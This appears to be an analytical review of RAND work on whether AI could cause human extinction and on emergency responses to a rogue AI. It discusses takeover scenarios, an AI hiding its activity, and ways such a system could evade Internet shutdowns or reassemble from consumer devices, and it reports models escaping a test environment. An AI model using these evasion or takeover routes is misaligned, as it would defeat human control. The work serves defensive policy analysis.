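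Vermeer argues that even if safeguards failed and an AI system launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. He reasons that people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the warheads burned the most fuel-rich places on Earth, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

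The comparison with the meteor is the weakest of these points. It shows that a nuclear winter would be milder than an event that killed most large animals, but not that farming peoples would survive it. Vermeer does hedge, writing that the war would "most likely" fall short of extinction. In October 2026 a study in *The Lancet* listed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to health, and Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reported that either could end humanity this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both are unlikely, according to the study. "Ending humanity" is a looser phrase than the RAND definition, so the study's conclusions and RAND's may differ less than the headlines suggest, though informed people do disagree on this question.

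### Pathogens

For disease, Vermeer gives a short piece of arithmetic. Take a disease that kills 99.99 percent of the people on Earth, far more than any known plague. One person in 10,000 survives:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so 800,000 survivors would be far more than enough. For only 4,000 to survive, the disease would have to kill 99.99995 percent of people, or all but one in two million.

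The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that everybody catches the disease, but optimistic because it leaves out how scattered the survivors would be. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and a small town would have one, and they would have to find each other before they could farm or raise children together. Humanity's survival would depend less on the total number of survivors than on whether a few thousand ended up in the same place.

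The team judged that someone could probably engineer a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, but that infecting everyone would be difficult. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to reach every one of them. People might help it with the early steps, knowingly or not, but by the end no helpers would be left, and the power stations and data centres that AI runs on would almost certainly have shut down. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out.

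### Geoengineering

The third scenario is deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer writes that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that stayed habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Anyone attempting this would have to hide production on that scale from international monitoring.

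This scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the researchers call it "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification, but say it is unclear what AI would contribute. AI therefore matters least in the scenario where extinction looks most physically achievable, since a human group with the same factories and secrecy could also carry it out.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. That is a fair summary of one negative result, one undecided result, and one positive result in which AI's role is unexplained. It does not confirm the starting hypothesis, and his article sounds more reassuring than the findings. His statement that it is not absurd to say AI could one day kill us all is closer to what was found.

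### Four capabilities

Across the scenarios, the team found that an AI system would need all of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it, because extinction would require further action after society had collapsed

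If any one of these requirements were missing, the attempt would fail. They are probably the most useful part of the work because they give governments warning signs to watch for. Even without agreeing on the probability of extinction, governments can check whether AI is gaining control of weapons or industrial plants, whether models deceive the people who test them, and how far robots could keep a power grid running.

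The first requirement is the most open to dispute. In a familiar thought experiment, an AI system turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories and kills everyone without having set out to. Vermeer insists that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing for these three, since each needs years of concealment or a hunt for the last survivors. However, if people stood in the way of what an AI system was built to do, it could adopt extinction as a means to that end, and would then have the objective without anyone having given it one. Vermeer allows for something like this when he writes that developers might unintentionally create AI with all four capabilities.

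### Several methods at once

The assessments above treat each threat separately, but the authors acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine them. For example, a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. They also note that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, including a natural one, so extinction could come long after the attack.

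A single catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people does not come near causing extinction, because it leaves 80 million alive. A second that kills 99 percent of the survivors leaves 800,000, and a third leaves 8,000, which is close to Vermeer's minimum.

The multiplication assumes that each catastrophe strikes the survivors of the last as hard as it would have struck everyone else. People who survived a pandemic because they were on a remote island are also likely to be far from any nuclear target. But an attacker who could see where the survivors were could aim at them. A combined attack also makes the fourth capability harder to meet, since strikes on cities would destroy machinery the AI system depended on. It's hard to say which of these effects would be strongest, but the finding that nuclear weapons alone would not cause extinction is no reason to discount them as part of a larger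 attack.

### The objection from loss of control

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply. The group objected that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI system would use only three methods, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. Its main criticism was that they had pictured the wrong sequence of events.

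Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands then surrendered, having lost roughly one in 8,000 of its nine million inhabitants in the bombing. An AI system that took control similarly, by force, persuasion or hired help, could decide afterwards what to do with the population. If it decided to kill people, it could use simple means and take centuries.

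An AI system already in control would avoid most of the obstacles that the RAND team found. It would have no need to hide, and it would command the factories. It could keep people alive to run the machines until it had built replacements for them. Of the four capabilities, only the objective of causing extinction would still be in serious doubt. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, describes the same order of events in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, and thinks that most people could die as a result.

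In RAND's defense, its researchers asked a narrower question, whether particular means could kill everyone, and the answer is useful whatever one thinks about AI taking power. The objection also assumes that AI could take control of the whole world and keep it, which is the hard part to establish. The Netherlands surrendered to a state with an army on Dutch soil, but other countries fought on, and the occupation lasted five years.

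Both sides have a point, but the Observatory's matters more to a reader who wants to know whether AI endangers humanity. The report's title and the headline of Vermeer's article both imply an answer to that general question, but the research covers only direct attack. The Observatory thought the full report was more balanced than the article and approved of the report's focus on AI's capabilities rather than its possible goals.

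### The case against halting AI

Vermeer argues that the possibility of extinction is not enough reason to stop developing AI. In his view, shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits. He thinks they care a great deal, and so should not give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even extinction.

Vermeer's argument is incomplete because how much benefit one should give up depends on how much risk that would remove, and his team had declined to estimate the risk. If AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a ten-year halt would forfeit 10 million lives. With eight billion people at risk, the halt would save as many lives on average as it forfeited if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.125 percentage points. If the true risk is near zero, the halt would forfeit far more lives than it saved. If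 the risk is 10 percent, the upper end of the range Vermeer quotes, the halt would only have to remove one-eightieth of it to make up for the lives forfeited. Vermeer presents the uncertainty as a reason to continue, but it is equally a reason to find out more.

Vermeer could answer that this kind of calculation would justify banning almost anything, because even a tiny, unprovable probability can outweigh other concerns when billions of lives are at stake. This is a common complaint against the precautionary principle. He could also cite his own historical work, where he expected a pause to fail unless people first agreed on the risks. If some developers stop and others carry on, the world loses some of the benefits and keeps most of the danger. That is a better argument than the one in the article, though it concerns whether a halt would work rather than whether one is desirable.

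There are also more options than Vermeer presents. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes several partial measures that American politicians were proposing by September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause on AI data centres and an agreement with China to ban superintelligence. A Democrat and a Republican in the House had introduced a bill requiring the largest AI firms to be able to disable their systems quickly. President Trump, meanwhile, called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced work. A ban on superintelligence alone would preserve most of the uses of AI that people value today, so Vermeer's objection to shutting everything down doesn't apply to it.

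Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would be worth taking even if AI turned out to be harmless, since people could use any of these threats against each other without it. Cutting nuclear arsenals fits oddly with his finding that they could not cause extinction, unless the concern is combined attacks. He also supports research on AI safety because the same precautions reduce smaller and more certain harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) expresses similar doubts but recommends addressing the more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. Vermeer's position depends on work to prevent extinction also reducing those other harms. Research into deception by AI models does both, but hardly anyone would study whether machines can survive without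 people except to prevent a disaster.

### Newer AI systems and older findings

AI has improved a great deal since the report came out in May 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In March 2025 this was about an hour on mostly software tasks. In November 2026 METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

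Some of the findings rest on the number of warheads, the size of the planet and calculations about survivors, which stay the same however capable AI becomes. The judgements about what AI can do are becoming outdated much faster. Vermeer had already noted in 2025 that developers were seeing models scheme and deceive. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The incident shows that a test environment meant to confine the models failed to do so. Klare goes too far in treating it as evidence that AI will pursue its own interests, because OpenAI had set the models to carry out cyberattacks.

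An AI that can break into computers is still far from being able to run chemical plants, and further from being able to keep a power grid running without people. Axios reported in September 2026 that, according to that year's International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Of the four capabilities, survival without human maintainers seems the most distant. It depends more on robotics and industry than on software, so METR's figures are a poor guide to when it might arrive.

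Opinion inside the industry has also shifted. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The forecasts Vermeer had cited gave lower probabilities over much longer periods. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that the press repeated Hubinger's number with little scrutiny and that AI companies have set the terms of the debate. Hubinger's estimate came without a scenario for how extinction would happen, and the RAND team distrusted estimates of that kind.

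There is no sign in the public record that Vermeer has revised his view. *Scientific American* printed the article in its September 2025 issue with the same conclusions, and the magazine lists nothing else by him. The Associated Press's September 2026 article on doomsday scenarios, which ABC News carried, still cited the 2025 report for RAND's position on nuclear weapons and engineered disease. By then Vermeer had moved on to loss of control, which the extinction report had left out.

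## Emergency options and a crisis exercise

In autumn 2025 RAND published two works by Vermeer on what a government could do after losing control of an AI system. One reports on a role-playing exercise and the other examines three emergency measures. Both came from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, which studies how AGI could affect national security and how governments might respond.

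The exercise report, *Infinite Potential*, came out in October 2025, with Vermeer as third of four authors. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, and they used the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", to find out what officials would want to have ready. Vermeer had already worked on robots with one of these co-authors, Gregory Smith, in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025).

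### A cyberattack of unknown origin

Each run of the exercise took two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario took place 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were at the time of the exercise.

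In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and that they were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

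Four groups, 50 people in all, played the scenario over two months beginning in spring 2025. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 people in the fourth group had government experience, while the third group had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so wrongly blaming China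 in the first turn could have alienated a country whose help the government needed in the second.

The participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to be able to switch off particular machines and leave the rest running, but doubted that the government could do it, because private companies run most such machines and many come from abroad. Some participants thought the machines would need built-in physical off switches in case the attacker controlled the software.

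Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Smith and colleagues list three priorities from the discussions: the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before any crisis. Rapid analysis would probably require help from AI companies, since most of the experts work there. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised telephone and data networks, so the government would need another way to talk to companies and allies.

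An exercise like this can't show how likely such a crisis is, or whether any of the proposed measures would work. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had spread around the world before the committee knew they existed, so the designers had built in much of the difficulty. The exercise report also doesn't score each need for its benefit and chance of success, as RAND's criminal justice panels did, which makes it hard to tell an urgent need from a passing suggestion.

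The finding about blame is stronger because it came up in all four groups, despite their different make-up, and does not depend on technical details of the AI. The researchers plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities added, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. That would test the recommendations better than asking people what they would like to have.

### Measures the United States could take alone

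In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer had heard such proposals from experts too. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or do as much harm as good. His November 2025 paper examines three of them: electromagnetic pulse, an Internet shutdown, and tool AI.

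Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as a system responsible for such an event. These definitions also cover minor incidents, so he limits the paper to the most extreme ones. In these, the AI system has spread around the world or is likely to, and somebody has determined that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the continuity of the US government. He has in mind a system with much the same capabilities as the one in the extinction report. The paper therefore starts after the authorities have identified the attacker, which the exercise participants found difficult.

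He chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. An AI system with copies in many countries could survive a measure that reached only some of them, and a crisis might leave no time for long negotiations. He excluded microwave weapons and missile strikes on power stations or data centres because they would be hard to scale up worldwide. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI system, and local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he thinks these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy.

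### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics connected to them. A US test in 1962 knocked out street lights and telephone service in Hawaii, more than 1,000 miles away, according to Vox. A pulse used against a rogue AI would be meant to destroy the AI's computers and power supply.

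For this to work, the pulse would have to damage enough of the right equipment. Buildings weaken it, large data centres may be particularly well shielded, and Vermeer sees no practical way to learn the real effect short of setting one off. The United States would also need enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. He illustrates the scale by supposing that the pulse must cover 10 percent of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land, and that each detonation covers 100,000 square kilometres strongly enough:

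150,000,000 × 0.10 = 15,000,000 square kilometres

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The 10 percent is only an example, and the number of detonations needed is proportional to it. If 5 percent of the land were enough, 75 would be needed.

The pulse would also have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people. A system with shielded robots or backup copies might recover, while people would have lost the electricity, computers and telephones they needed to fight it. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though what they saw would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. The United States could explain the plan to persuade them, but it would then no longer be acting alone, which was the option's main attraction.

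The authorities would need fewer detonations if they knew which data centres the AI system was using. But they could then cut the power to those centres instead, with much less damage and less risk of war. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option.

### Internet shutdown

Shutting down the Internet would be meant to stop a rogue AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Engineers built the Internet to survive failures, so it has few central points to attack. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupting the one that looks up addresses, and physically cutting connections.

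To stop traffic between networks, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all the largest network operators at the same time and then quickly halt their traffic. Most of these operators are probably based in other countries. The shutdown would also fail if the AI system could find other routes through smaller networks, which Vermeer thinks a highly capable system might do.

The domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into a numerical address, looks easier to shut down, but doing so might not stop a rogue AI. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many networks keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day after the central servers stopped. A rogue AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, because DNS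 is, as Vermeer writes, "a solution to a human problem".

Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to cut all of these in time. Cutting only the busiest would seriously disrupt traffic but not stop it.

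Any of these methods would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of industrial plants. They would only contain the AI system, so people would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the Internet.

Ross Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the paper, is less concerned about making the shutdown complete. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, although copies would probably keep spreading. A partial shutdown seems reasonable for a government that wants to gain time, but it is not enough for one that needs to be sure the AI is contained.

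### AI against AI

Vermeer uses "tool AI" to mean a narrow AI model whose ability to act on its own has been removed or restricted. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search infected systems for the rogue AI and delete it.

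Both the vermin and the hunter would have to be able to break into computers. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could, since the rogue AI would presumably have shown that AI can do it. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could eliminate them. The hunter would have to be strong enough to win while staying under human control, and he suspects that no system could do both, because the restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it could.

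The label "tool AI" fits these programs badly, because software that spreads by itself, rewrites itself and fights an intelligent opponent can do a great deal on its own. Vermeer acknowledges the danger of losing control of it and calls the option highly speculative, but he still rates it as more likely to work than the other two. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

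Gruetzemacher would save such programs for a later stage. They do not immediately cut off the power, networks and computers that a rogue AI depends on, so he thinks they would be more useful for removing it after other measures have contained it. Controlling the hunter program would still be a problem, but its operators would have more time to test it.

Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the three options, starting with tool AI, then shutting down the Internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. But the options could interfere with each other. A hunter AI that spreads through the Internet can't follow the rogue AI once the Internet is off, and a pulse could destroy the data centres that the hunter runs on.

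### Local measures and planning

Vermeer draws three initial conclusions. Existing technical tools may not work against an AI system that has spread around the world. Governments should therefore plan and coordinate with others before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and unlikely to be enough. If there is no good remedy, preventing such a crisis matters most.

How much these conclusions depend on leaving out local measures varies with how far the AI system has spread. If it already has copies in dozens of countries, switching off one data centre leaves the rest running, and the first conclusion stands. But Vermeer's scope also includes a system that is only likely to spread. Cutting the power could end that crisis before it became global, so the paper leaves out what may be the best option in this case.

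Such an opportunity might last only for the short period Gruetzemacher describes, when a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up copies elsewhere. On his scale of responses, the lowest level covers measures confined to a single data centre, and the next covers shutdowns of computing clusters or whole cloud regions. He expects few cases in between, because a system that has got out of one data centre has probably spread to more than two or three.

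*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the conditions for an off switch to work: people must notice the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. They are much easier to meet for one known data centre than for the whole Internet.

The second conclusion depends heavily on the measures Vermeer left out. He expects advance planning to allow many local, regional and national responses at once, instead of a single global one. This is sensible, but he has not examined whether those responses would work. They might not, because, as Gruetzemacher notes, a rogue AI could hide parts of itself on consumer devices and reassemble when the authorities restored the networks. A coordinated power cut would then have to last until somebody found the hidden parts.

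RAND colleagues Somani, Friedman and others had already recommended comprehensive emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025). Gruetzemacher adds that stockpiling medicines, securing food supplies and building spare power capacity would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because fewer people would die as a result.

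Preventing a crisis is still worthwhile even if local measures work well, because an emergency blackout does harm even when it succeeds. Vermeer's rogue AI paper does not compare ways of preventing a crisis, but he explores one in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, written with Chad Heitzenrater, his co-author on industrial control systems. That paper proposes building defences on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, such as the laws of physics and information theory.

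In their example, two people exchange messages while an AI system tries to read them. As the assumed attacker becomes more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment, and adopt post-quantum cryptography. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so extra computing power does not help the attacker. The AI could still try to persuade a person to hand over the key, but it might fail or reveal itself. The defenders could also require several people to approve any access.

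The authors present this as a hypothesis. The example is a fairly easy case, because two people can protect a message far more thoroughly than a country can protect its hospitals, factories and power stations. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the RAND work optimistic but notes that success would be very valuable. Defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work if a hostile state or a single company were directing it.

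### The Vox interview and the incidents of 2026

In the interview with Vox, published on 2 January 2026, Vermeer said he thinks an AI catastrophe that causes extinction is improbable, but that loss of control is likely enough for governments to prepare for it. He gave no figure for either. He said of a malevolent AI that had spread around the world, "We have only bad options left to us." He was concerned that governments were planning so little, and mentioned smaller losses of control that should already have convinced some decision-makers that planning was needed.

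A more serious incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, followed in July. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI's models roamed the Internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. This fits Vermeer's definition of a loss-of-control event, though it was far from the global catastrophe in his paper. Ordinary local measures, such as revoking logins and shutting down servers, suit an incident of this size, but four days is a long time to leave a system free if it is trying to copy itself.

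By September, AI companies were building ways to stop their own systems in an emergency, but researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Vermeer does not appear to have commented publicly on the July incident or published anything further on rogue AI in 2026.
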